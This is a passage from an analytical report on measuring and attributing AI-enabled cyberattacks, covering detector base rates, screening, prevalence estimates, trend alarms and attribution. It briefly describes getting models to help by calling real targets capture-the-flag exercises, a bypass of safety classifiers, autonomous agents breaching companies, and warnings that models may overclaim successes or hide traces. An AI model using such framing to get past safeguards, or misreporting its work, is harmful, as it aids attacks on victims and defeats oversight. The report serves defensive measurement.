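Missing almost a third of the intrusions makes little difference to how much the officer can trust an alarm, but even a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would make nearly all alarms false. Axelsson treats every ten records as one event, so at that rate the officer would get 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Several of the detectors Axelsson compared had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high for this office, though a few came close to what it needed.

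Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging a detector, because one that never raised an alarm would still classify 99.998% of the records correctly.

The office is invented, and Axelsson calls its probabilities subjective, but the argument depends only on attacks being rare compared with everything else in the logs. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the problem remained and that it was still unclear how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be.

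### The same test at different base rates

Bayes' rule gives the predictive value positive, the share of flagged sessions that are true cases, from three numbers:

**Predictive value positive = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]**

The numerator is the share of all sessions that are real cases and get flagged. The denominator adds the share that are innocent but get flagged.

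Suppose a test for attackers' AI agents has 90% sensitivity and 99.99% specificity, and runs on a million sessions. These figures are illustrative.

| Attackers' agents per million sessions | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

At the rate in the first row, which is close to what Palisade's decoy servers recorded in early 2025, an analyst would have to investigate about 112 alarms to find one agent. At one agent per thousand sessions, nine in ten alarms from the same test are right. A detector that engineers tried in 2024 and gave up on could therefore be worth trying again.

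Alarms can become much more reliable even while attacks remain a small share of events. By Axelsson's formula, with perfect detection and a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, a rise from 2 attacks in 100,000 events to 1 in 1,000 lifts the share of real alarms from 2% to 50%. Axelsson himself thought that attacks would have to reach perhaps 30% of activity to change the result, and he expected logs to grow faster than intrusions. He was also writing about intrusions of every kind. AI agents started from almost nothing, so their share can grow a thousandfold even if the total number of intrusions barely changes.

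*VX-One* (2026) shows how much a detector's results can vary with the base rate. It tested a two-stage detector on several days of recorded network traffic. On the Friday, when attacks made up 41% of the traffic, the detector could classify about 42% of the traffic with an error rate of 5% or less. On the Thursday, when attacks made up 0.5%, no setting kept the combined system's error rate to 10% or less. The Monday had no attacks, so every alarm was false. The kinds of attack also differed between days, which may explain part of the gap.

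Investigators can raise the base rate by choosing where to look. If 10 of every 100 confirmed break-ins involved an AI agent, a mediocre test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would give 9 true alarms and 4.5 false ones. Two thirds of its alarms would be right, a far higher share than with the much more accurate test on raw traffic at one agent per million.

Some tests are also far more specific than 99.99%. Even if every potential agent that Reworr and Volkov flagged was a mistake, their planted-text test wrongly flagged only one visit per million, whereas a test with 99.99% specificity would have wrongly flagged 100. At least one of their flags was probably a mistake, because the visitor often paused for more than ten seconds between commands, which the researchers took as a sign of a human.

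### When innocent agents multiply

A test's specificity depends on what innocent sessions look like, so it can fall even if the test stays the same. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) warned that a detection rule can raise more false alarms when a new kind of harmless activity appears that its designer did not foresee. Employees' AI agents are an example. In 2024, a rule that flagged sessions for adapting quickly to errors would have encountered few harmless AI agents. By June 2026, Sophos was seeing coding agents switch methods after being blocked, much as an intruder would.

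If specificity drops to 99%, the million sessions produce about 10,000 false alarms instead of 100:

| Attackers' agents per million sessions | Alarms that are right at 99.99% specificity | Alarms that are right at 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 100 | 47% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 48% |

If one session in a thousand is run by an attacker's agent, the test still finds 900 of these agents, but it now raises almost 11,000 alarms in total. Attackers' agents would have to become about a hundred times more common to bring the share of correct alarms back to its earlier level. Cheaper and more capable agents increase both the number of attackers' agents and the number of false alarms, and nobody can predict which effect will be stronger at a given company.

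A detector's operator can measure the false-alarm rate by running the test every month on a fresh sample of sessions known to be innocent, including sessions from the operator's own staff's agents. Excluding agents that the company can positively identify as its own would recover much of the lost specificity.

A coding agent's routine work can look much like data theft. According to *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), an article on a developer's blog, an update on 9 July made the safety check in OpenAI's coding agent Codex flag ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as attempts to steal data. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. These false alarms came from a change in the detector rather than in the traffic, but any rule for detecting data theft will have to distinguish it from the uploads that coding agents make all day.

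### A cheap screen, then a costly check

Hospitals often give everyone a cheap test and then give a better one to those who test positive. The same approach works on computer sessions. Suppose one session in a thousand involves an attacker's agent, and that the screen and the check each have 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity:

| | Attackers' agents | Innocent sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 1,000 | 999,000 |
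| Flagged by the screen | 900 | 9,990 |
| Flagged by the check as well | 810 | 100 |

The share of correct alarms rises from 8% to 89%, and the more demanding check has to examine only about 1% of the sessions, but the system now misses 190 agents instead of 100. At one agent per million sessions, two stages are not enough, because there would still be 100 false alarms for less than one true alarm.

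Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, make a similar calculation for software that judges whether a test attack on a chatbot has succeeded. Suppose 5% of attacks succeed, and a simple text-matching judge catches 90% of those but also flags 30% of the failed attacks. Only 14% of the attacks it flags will have succeeded. Adding a second judge raises this to 57%, but lowers the share of successful attacks caught from 90% to about 77%. These figures are predictions from a model, not measurements.

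AI companies already screen requests this way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system for blocking help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In one version, a small classifier read everything and passed about 10% of exchanges to a larger one that cost three times as much to run. By those figures, the pair cost a little under half as much as running the larger classifier on everything. The final version screened exchanges with a probe of the model's internal activity and flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an older system. That is still 500 alarms per million exchanges. If one exchange in a million were dangerous, at least 499 of those alarms would be false.

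The screen in this system only refers exchanges to the second stage, so frequent errors are acceptable. In *VX-One*, by contrast, the lightweight first stage made final decisions. Its flags were right only about 6% of the time on the Thursday, and they worsened the results of the better second stage.

#### When both tests make the same mistakes

These gains assume that the two tests err independently. Suppose a tenth of the screen's false alarms come from employees' agents that the second check always flags as intruders too. In the example above, false alarms after both stages would rise from about 100 to about 1,090, and the share of alarms that are right would fall from 89% to 43%. If the second check repeated all of the screen's false alarms, it would remove none of them, and it would still delay alarms and miss a few more intruding agents.

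Noumi and colleagues point out that an AI model given two different prompts will tend to fail on the same inputs with both. They recommend a second stage that comes from a different provider, uses another kind of evidence, or applies a fixed rule about something the first-stage model can't fake. Palisade's planted text and time limit are a good pair in this respect. For a company, the best second check may be asking the account's owner whether they started an agent. The owner could be wrong or lying, but not for the reasons that mislead a classifier.

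When the second stage is a person, a published false alarm rate can leave out most of that person's workload. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a detector that could refer doubtful items to a reviewer. The detector referred 68.5% of all traffic. Its false alarm rate was either 11.7% or 1.5%, depending on how the evaluators counted referrals, and readers could not have worked out the reviewer's workload from either figure. The test data must have been mostly attacks, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer referrals, but few organisations would have enough reviewers to handle even a tenth of that share.

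### Where to set the threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before anything happens. A lower threshold catches more attackers and flags more innocent people. If a false alarm costs F and a missed attack costs M, acting is cheaper on average when:

**Probability that the session is an attack > F ÷ (F + M)**

If a missed attack does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, it is worth acting on any session with more than a 1% chance of being an attack, even though most of the resulting alarms may be false. The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Keeping a copy of the logs does almost no harm, while a ban can stop someone's work for days, so the same detector should have a low threshold for copying logs and a high one for bans. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses another option, waiting before acting on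 an alarm. This allows more evidence to arrive, but there is little time to wait if an intruder needs only three hours.

The formula treats the harm from a missed attack and the harm from a false alarm as if one party bore both, which is rarely true. When an AI company misses an attack, the victim bears most of the damage. When it wrongly bans a security researcher, the researcher loses work, and users of the software being tested may be left with an unrepaired flaw. The company loses a customer and perhaps some goodwill. The threshold that suits the company could therefore be too strict or too lax for everyone else.

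Anthropic has been unusually open about accepting false alarms. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company set the model's cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. In June, after Amazon researchers found a way around these safeguards, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to a less capable model, so a false alarm is less disruptive than a refusal or a ban would be.

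A better classifier can reduce both false alarms and misses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company first blocked almost all biology questions because a single miss could be catastrophic. The company later rewrote the rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier, which cut blocked requests by about 85%. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches dangerous requests, but the announcement gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from a better classifier rather than a looser threshold.

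#### Security researchers

Better classifiers help less with telling professional security testers from criminals. Anthropic blocks penetration testing and bug bounty work on Fable 5 because this work differs from crime in who does it and with whose permission, and a request can't prove either. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* also warns that its monitoring may affect security professionals. Both companies offer looser safeguards to people they have vetted.

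Vetting works as a second test based on different evidence. It also removes from the general pool many of the innocent users who most resemble attackers, so alarms about everyone else are more likely to be right. But it takes time and leaves some people out. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) aims to decide on defensive access in two days and on access for penetration testers in two weeks, though penetration testers currently wait longer. Individuals can apply only for defensive access, so independent researchers can't get access for penetration testing. Even approved users should expect some wrongful blocks, and anyone who steals an approved account also gets its looser safeguards.

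Nobody has published how often AI companies wrongly ban security researchers. The nearest figures cover bans of every kind. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. If everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban, more than 99% of the bans were right. If those people were wrongly banned as often as the ones who appealed, about 89% of the bans were right. The true share could fall outside that range, because some innocent users never appeal and reviewers make mistakes too. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing separate figures for cyber bans and having outsiders review a random sample of those that nobody appealed.

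## How many attacks are missed, and is a rise real?

Analysts can't count attacks that nobody noticed, so they have to estimate the number from the attacks they know about. Epidemiologists have methods for this, but each relies on assumptions that AI-enabled attacks can easily violate.

### Correcting an imperfect test

Suppose investigators run a test for AI use on 1,000 break-ins and it flags 12% of them. Some flags are wrong, and the test has also missed some real cases. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for both errors:

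**True share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

The top of the fraction subtracts the rate at which the test flags innocent cases, and the bottom scales up what remains to allow for missed ones. With 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the true share is 0.07 ÷ 0.75, or 9.3%. The answer depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated true share when the test flags 12% |
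|---|---|
| 95% | 9.3% |
| 90% | 2.9% |
| 85% | −4.6% |

A negative share is impossible, so at least one of the inputs to the last row is wrong. A test with 85% specificity would flag about 15% of break-ins even if no attacker used AI.

In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to rapid HIV tests of 225 pregnant people in East Africa. Twelve (5.3%) tested positive, and the correction lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. But the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty came from the test's specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people known not to have HIV. An agency that wanted to correct the results of a test for AI use would need a few hundred intrusions known to involve no AI, and might have to hire human testers to stage them.

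The error rates also have to fit the cases under study. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation of pandemic surveillance, notes that the correction is unbiased in large samples only if the test's characteristics stay constant. Employees' use of AI agents makes that unlikely here. Suppose the flagged share rises from 12% to 16% in a year while specificity falls from 95% to 90%. The estimated share of cases in which attackers used AI then falls from 9.3% to 8.6%, even though the flagged share rose.

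The formula covers only the break-ins that somebody tested. In the HIV study, 19 people refused the test. Edwards and colleagues gave extra weight to tested people who resembled those who refused, which raised the estimate to 2.5%. Companies that never investigate a break-in are a much larger group than the people who refused the test, and they probably differ more from the companies that do investigate.

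### Comparing two lists

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists developed for counting animals, uses the overlap between two lists. Suppose one list has 120 AI-enabled attacks, another has 90, and 30 appear on both. The first list therefore caught 30 of the second list's 90, or a third. If it also caught a third of all attacks, there were about 360. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a version by Chapman, which is more reliable when the overlap is small:

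**Estimated total = (first list + 1) × (second list + 1) ÷ (cases on both + 1) − 1**

This gives 121 × 91 ÷ 31 − 1, or about 354 attacks. Together, the two lists contain 180 different attacks, so about 174 attacks are on neither list.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect an attack's chance of being on the other. Publishers of attack reports routinely break this assumption because they read one another. Suppose the second list's editor copied 20 of the 30 shared cases from the first list. Those 20 are not evidence of how many attacks the editor would have found alone. Without them, the second list has 70 attacks and the overlap is 10, so the estimate rises to 780, more than double the estimate with them included.

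Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call such cases "precaptured". They studied three official lists of people in England with serious drug problems who were in treatment, had been arrested for possession, or were on probation. The lists held 192,551 people, some of whom one service had referred to another. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly and gave estimated totals from 288,000 to 927,000. Following the standard procedure would have meant choosing the highest estimate, which experts considered infeasible.

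Estimates can also be wrong because some cases are easier for everyone to find. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that doctors are more likely to report severe cases, which can make the estimated total too low. Lists of attacks are biased in the same way towards well-known victims. Analysts can reduce this error by making separate estimates for large and small victims.

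The estimate can also be too high. Security companies give the same group different names, so an analyst may fail to notice that two entries describe one attack. If the analyst overlooked 10 of the 30 matches, the estimate would rise from 354 to 523. The estimate is also too high when the two lists cover different attackers. For example, an AI company's logs and the recovered files of people who run open-weight models would barely overlap, even if there were few attacks.

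*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources, since analysts can't detect dependence between two lists from those lists alone. The advice is sensible, but Jones and colleagues had three lists and still couldn't settle on a total. When they added a fourth, of prisoners, the best-fitting model gave an even less plausible estimate of 1.6 million. Knowing which sources pass cases to which matters more than having another list. Editors of incident databases could help by recording where they first learned of each attack.

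### When nobody finds anything

If investigators examine *n* independent break-ins and find no AI use, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 300 break-ins, that limit is 1%. If AI were involved in 1% of break-ins, investigators would have about a 5% chance of finding no cases in 300.

This assumes that investigators recognise AI every time it is used. If they recognise it only half the time, 300 investigations count as 150, and the limit doubles to 2%. Three hundred computers broken into by the same intruder would count as one investigation.

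The result is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. Drug regulators use this rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. They prefer it to rates calculated from voluntary reports, although it can make a very rare side effect look more common than it is.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two questions about any count of zero: how thoroughly people looked, and how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to Anthropic's statement in September 2026 that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos. Outsiders can't calculate an upper limit on the number of attackers missed without knowing how many accounts Anthropic's investigators examined and what share of attackers they would have caught.

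### Four ways to get a rise without more attacks

The number of recorded attacks is the number of real attacks multiplied by the share that gets recorded. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Justice Department finding that victims report 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement. If that share rose to 30%, police would record twice as much cybercrime even if the actual amount stayed the same.

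The recorded share can grow because more people look for AI use, their detectors improve, they widen their definition, or press interest leads victims and companies to publish cases they would once have kept quiet. The table gives a rough judgement of whether each factor contributed to the main reported increases.

| Reported increase | More looking | Better detectors | Wider definition | Press interest |
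|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned Claude accounts rated medium risk or higher: 33% to 56% within a year | Possible | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Published AI-enabled attacks: 80 in 2025, 177 by mid-November 2026 | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Likely |
| New ARTEX consoles per week: under 10 in August, at least 900 after 8 October | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| AI-assisted attacks seen by Britain's NCSC: a "marked rise" since September | Possible | Possible | Unknown | Possible |
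| Japanese reports of leaked data: 303 in September, 830 in half of October | Possible | Possible | Yes, if read as AI attacks | Possible |
| Cyberattacks worldwide: up 70% from 2023 to 2025 | Possible | Possible | Yes, if read as AI attacks | Unlikely |

The last row comes from the OECD's *AI-Driven Cyber Attacks Surge Globally, Increasing Harm to Organizations* (2026), an entry in its automated incident monitor. The entry reports a record 1,968 attacks a week in 2025, presumably an average per organisation, and attributes the increase to attackers' use of AI and automation. But the figure covers cyberattacks in general, so it can't show how many used AI or whether AI caused the rise.

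#### Anthropic's banned accounts

In the study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in the share of risky accounts from 33% to 56%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a short version for a wider audience, repeats the percentages without this caveat. The researchers also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That may well be true, but a change in the share of risky accounts can't show it.

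The attackers' use of Claude changed much less than their risk ratings. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. This is some evidence that the change in ratings didn't come from Anthropic keeping fuller records of each attacker, since fuller records should have raised the number of techniques per account.

But it also suggests that the ratings may exaggerate the change. Most accounts were low risk in the first half and medium risk in the second. If many scored just below the boundary, a small increase would have moved them into medium risk. Average scores for each half would show whether this happened.

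Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to catch the kinds of attackers that scored highest, so a repeat of the study would probably find a larger share of high-risk accounts even if attackers hadn't changed.

#### Published attacks

The entries in *AI Hacking Incidents* allow a rough check on how much of the rise extra attention could explain. Entries in which AI carried out attack work rose from 13 in 2025 to 79 in 2026, about sixfold. All other entries rose from 67 to 98, or 46%. If extra attention affected both kinds equally, it could explain a rise of at most 46% in each, and attacks carried out by AI would still have risen about fourfold.

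That assumption is doubtful because publishers had come to favour cases involving agents, so the fourfold figure is probably too high. But this preference would explain the whole difference only if publishers' likelihood of reporting an agent's attack, relative to any other AI-enabled attack, had risen about fourfold.

#### Britain's two statements

Martin reported a view from early November that exploitation had not yet risen. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a marked rise in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. These statements can both be true, because the first concerned newly found flaws and the second concerned agents attacking weaknesses that were already known. The NCSC may also have received more reports in between.

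Martin reported that the NCSC also described current agentic frameworks as noisy and easy to detect. If criminals who used to break in quietly switched to these tools, defenders would detect more of their attacks even if the number of attacks stayed the same. This could explain some of the marked rise, but the agency gave no figures, so nobody outside it can tell how much.

### Is the rise real?

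AI agents almost certainly carried out many more intrusions in autumn 2026 than a year earlier. ARTEX came out only in July 2026, so there were no ARTEX attacks in 2025 for observers to miss. Security companies, the NCSC and the FBI all reported attacks with agentic frameworks, and a non-profit's honeypots recorded attacks from more than 80 addresses running them. Wiz said that requests for its incident responders had tripled. Victims usually call for help because someone has broken in, whether or not they suspect AI, so greater interest in AI is unlikely to explain most of that increase.

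Nobody can say how large the rise was. Some ARTEX users had probably attacked people before with other tools, so part of the increase in AI-enabled attacks comes from the same criminals changing methods. The total number of cyberattacks may have grown much less.

The evidence for a rise between early 2025 and spring 2026, before ARTEX, is weaker. Anthropic's data and the published cases both suggest that attackers were giving AI more of the work, and the GTG-1002 campaign shows that at least one group was giving it a large share by September 2025. The change was probably real, but the increase from 33% to 56% is a poor measure of its size, because improved detection and a boundary between risk ratings could account for much of that increase.

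### Separating more attacks from more detection

An AI company could measure the effect of better classifiers by keeping its old ones. Suppose its classifiers flagged 100 attackers' accounts last year, and improved classifiers flagged 200 this year. If last year's classifiers flag 130 accounts in this year's logs, attackers' activity has risen by about 30%, and the other 70 accounts come from better detection. Attackers may have learned to avoid the old classifiers, so the true rise could be more than 30%. If the company still has last year's logs, running the new classifiers on them would help check this. Fixed decoys with unchanged tests allow the same kind of comparison for attackers who don't use that company's models.

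Analysts also need to know how many break-ins investigators examined. If investigators found AI use in 20 of 100 break-ins last year and 60 of 300 this year, the number of cases tripled but the share stayed at 20%. The comparison works best when investigators choose break-ins at random, because otherwise they may pick the ones that already seem to involve AI.

Agreement between sources is more convincing when they have different weaknesses. Console scans miss careful operators, AI companies' logs miss open-weight models, and Japan's reports include no question about AI. If all three rise together, the rise would be false only if a different error inflated each one or a single event affected them all. Publicity about ARTEX in October could have done the latter by leading curious people to install the tool, victims to check their systems and companies to publish. Decoys at fixed addresses help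 here because news coverage has little effect on what they record.

Analysts should be just as suspicious of a fall in detected attacks. Attackers can move to open-weight models, and *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* warns that AI models may get better at hiding traces of their activity. The NCSC also warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

### An alarm for the next rise

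Weekly counts go up and down by chance, so one high week doesn't mean much. Several slightly high weeks in a row mean more, even if none stands out. The cumulative-sum method, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up these small excesses:

**New total = old total + this week's count − 12, or zero if the result is negative**

Suppose a network of decoys normally records about 10 AI agents a week. Each week, the analyst subtracts 12 from the count and adds the result to a running total, which isn't allowed to fall below zero. Subtracting 12 rather than 10 keeps ordinary variation from building up. The analyst raises an alarm when the total reaches 10.

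| Week | Agents recorded | Excess over 12 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 17 | 5 | 10: alarm |

A simpler rule that required a single week above 20 would not yet have raised an alarm. If the total could fall below zero, a quiet summer could build up a large negative total, which a real rise in autumn would have to cancel out before triggering the alarm.

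The analyst can get an earlier warning by choosing a lower alarm level, at the cost of more false alarms. The next table gives approximate results for a network that normally records 10 agents a week, if the counts vary only by chance:

| Alarm level | False alarms while nothing has changed | Average delay after a rise to 15 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About two a year | 2 to 3 weeks |
| 10 | About one every three years | About 4 weeks |
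| 15 | About one every 20 years | About 6 weeks |

If an alarm only means that an analyst spends a day checking the data, two false alarms a year are acceptable in exchange for detecting a rise a week or two sooner. An agency that issued a national warning after every alarm would want a higher level. It could also use both levels, the lower to start an investigation and the higher to start preparing a warning.

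Real counts would cause more false alarms than the table suggests, because attacks come in clusters. One operator who hits 15 decoys in a week could trigger the alarm alone, so the analyst should count operators where possible. Published cases are even less suitable, since one large report from an AI company can add dozens in a day. The method also can't distinguish more attacks from better detection. If engineers improved the decoys' test in week two, the same four counts would still set off the alarm, so the analyst should first check whether anything about the decoys has changed.

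## Can anyone show that AI was used, and by whom?

A count of AI-enabled attacks depends on somebody deciding, for each attack, that an AI model took part. Analysts use the word "attribution" for working out who was behind an attack. When AI may be involved, the word can refer to four different questions:

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the attacker use AI? | A record of a model at work in this attack |
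| Which model? | The AI company's logs, or the attacker's settings checked against network records |
| Who directed it? | Links from the activity to a person, and from that person to any employer or government |
| Did AI make the difference? | A comparison with what the same attacker could have done without it |

Investigators can sometimes tell that AI was used without knowing which model it was or who ran it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the break-in at the company from start to finish. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes the company's remark that the model was "still not known", and Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible either. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies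 say* reports that, five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it. Hugging Face had recognised the use of AI by itself, but it learned the model and the operator only because OpenAI came forward. Vectra AI's *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* notes that few of the usual clues were present: there was no online persona, no group of operators reusing familiar methods, and the control traffic moved between public services.

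### Did the attacker use AI?

The table ranks the evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it proves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company's logs that match the victim's records | A model issued commands that reached the victim | The user may be an authorised tester, and the model may have claimed successes it didn't have |
| Prompts and session files from the attacker's machine | Someone asked a model for this work | The files may be incomplete or altered, or the AI may have done only unrelated work |
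| Malware that calls a model | Its author built it to use AI | Nobody may have used it in an attack, or the call may have failed |
| Traces of an agentic offensive framework | Someone ran software that behaves like that tool | Anyone can copy the tool's labels into an ordinary script |
| Code that looks machine-written | AI may have helped write it | A person may have copied it from a public example, or may simply write long comments |
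| Speed | A program sent the commands | Ordinary scripts are just as fast |

An AI company's logs are much weaker evidence when they can't be matched to a victim. Cisco Talos found that attackers often got models to help by describing a real target as a "capture the flag" exercise, a hacking contest on practice machines. Real contestants describe their work the same way, so the conversation alone may not show whether anyone attacked a real company.

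Recovered files can be good evidence even when the conversations are missing. In another case, Talos had no transcript from an operator who stole passwords and keys from web applications, but it had the standing instructions for the operator's AI agent. The instructions required the agent to launch at least three research agents before writing code for any new service. A separate file listed 121 kinds of command that were approved in advance. These files leave little doubt that AI helped build the tools, but they are weaker evidence that the agent carried out any particular break-in.

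Malware that calls a language model has not necessarily been used in an attack. Russian state-sponsored attackers used LAMEHUG against Ukrainian targets in 2025, and it queried a language model for commands during the attack (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026). HONESTCUE gets code from Gemini that downloads further malware and runs it in memory, leaving no telltale files on the victim's disk. But Google had not linked it to any attack campaign and thought its developer was testing ideas for later, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. A count of attacks should therefore include LAMEHUG but not HONESTCUE, which on that evidence was only a precursor.

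#### Adding up weak signs

Several weak signs can together support a firm conclusion. In October 2025 the security company Volexity concluded with high confidence that a group with suspected links to China was using language models. It wrote that no single data point could prove this, and relied on the combination of nonsensical decisions, a fast pace and a wide variety of campaigns (The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*).

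Such signs add more evidence when they have separate causes. Suppose investigators start with a 10% chance that an attacker used AI, then find three signs that are each three times as common among attackers who do. If the signs are independent, the odds rise from 1:9 to 27:9, which is a 75% chance. But the signs might share a cause other than AI, since a large team of inexperienced people might also work fast, run varied campaigns and make strange decisions. If the three signs always occur together, they count as one sign, and the chance is 25%.

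*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* warns that attackers could also imitate or suppress the behaviour that defenders associate with AI. For example, someone hiding a small, skilled team might want investigators to blame an AI agent.

### Which model, and did it make the difference?

Investigators who recognise an attacker's tool often still can't tell which model it used, because tools such as ARTEX work with any large language model. The attacker's own notes can also name the wrong model. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. A criminal who bought this access would have files full of references to Claude, and investigators who trusted those files would blame the wrong company. The provider's logs, or network records showing where the requests went, would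 be more reliable.

An attacker may also use several models. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a campaign that used DeepSeek for reconnaissance and Claude for harder tasks. They also cite an experiment in which the success rate for writing malicious code was 3% when two models worked separately and 43% when the work was split between them. In a case like that, each provider could truthfully say that its model alone would rarely have been enough.

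Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean the extra harm an attacker does with AI compared with without it, and looks for it in an attack's speed, scale and depth. Nobody can rerun a real attack without the AI, so investigators have to estimate what the attacker could have done without it. The best clue is usually the attacker's own skill. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an inexperienced attacker whose recovered sessions documented at least 14 breaches. This person probably would not have managed all of them without AI. The sessions contained no sign that the attacker made any money from the breaches, so AI probably increased the attacker's access more than their profit.

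The case without a transcript is less clear. Talos judged the operator to be a novice-to-intermediate programmer who had used AI to expand publicly available exploit code. Someone with that skill could perhaps have run the public code without AI, against fewer targets. Judging skill from an attacker's files is also risky, because an expert who delegates everything to an agent may leave much the same files as a beginner.

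Researchers could get firmer answers by recruiting people of similar skill, giving a random half of them an AI agent, and asking everyone to break into the same practice network. This experiment would measure how much a model helps people on average, but not how much it helped a particular criminal. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* suggests that governments could require extra safeguards on a particular model if evidence showed that it had substantially helped many attacks.

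### Who directed it?

Investigators used to learn a lot about who was behind an attack from how sophisticated it was, because few groups could run many complex intrusions at once. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. A hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator had each run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

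Shared code has also become a weaker clue to who is behind an attack. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that reused code exposed the connections between Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame, three pieces of malware from around 2010. But an AI agent can write new code for every victim, and unrelated attackers now download the same frameworks. McCarthy and Ramati warn that activity labelled "ARTEX" comes from multiple unrelated operators. Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including Salt Typhoon* (2026) lists groups from both countries that Microsoft has seen using the ARTEX tool. Treating ARTEX as one group's signature would combine the work of two governments and an unknown number of criminals.

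Other clues can point to the wrong person. Stolen AI keys make an attack seem to come from the keys' owner, and residential proxies make it seem to come from somebody's home. The hours when an attack is active are weaker evidence of who is behind it if agents keep working while their operators are away, as they did for the group in Hunan that Anthropic investigated. The times when an operator typed instructions are still informative, but the victim sees only the agent's activity.

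#### What still works

Attackers still need servers, and *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* examines the certificates that one attacker's server used to identify itself to other computers. From late June 2026, these certificates listed the server's name as "www" and used a changing series of bland company names, such as "Cloud Platform". The researchers used these details to look for the operator's activity elsewhere. The server's address had presented a different certificate in 2025, during an operation with malware called ShadowPad, but the researchers judged that certificate unrelated. Anyone who assumed that the address had always had the same user could have blamed the wrong group.

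Matching traces, such as the task numbers that linked the ARTEX-Harvester attacks, can also show that one operator was behind several attacks without identifying the operator.

Targets can suggest an attacker's motive. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 repeatedly targeted Ukrainian officials and makers of military drones, and Anthropic found that its evidence fitted public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian group. But a list of targets may now reflect what an AI agent scanned more than what its operator cared about. The group in Hunan used its agents against organisations around the world, while its members focused their hands-on work on victims in China.

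Mistakes are probably the most useful clue. The inexperienced attacker in Help Net Security's report asked Claude to edit a résumé that contained a full name and location. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* retells a case from Unit 42 in which an agent exposed the whole operation, including its operator's aliases, by opening a file server in its own home directory.

Investigators can identify an attacker without learning who that person works for. Anthropic found that two members of the Hunan group were students, and that the group collected material matching a state's intelligence priorities. They could have been working for the state, for a company that sells to it, or on their own in the hope of getting a job. Payment records or messages from a client would help distinguish these possibilities, but an AI company's logs may contain neither.

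### The dispute over GTG-1002

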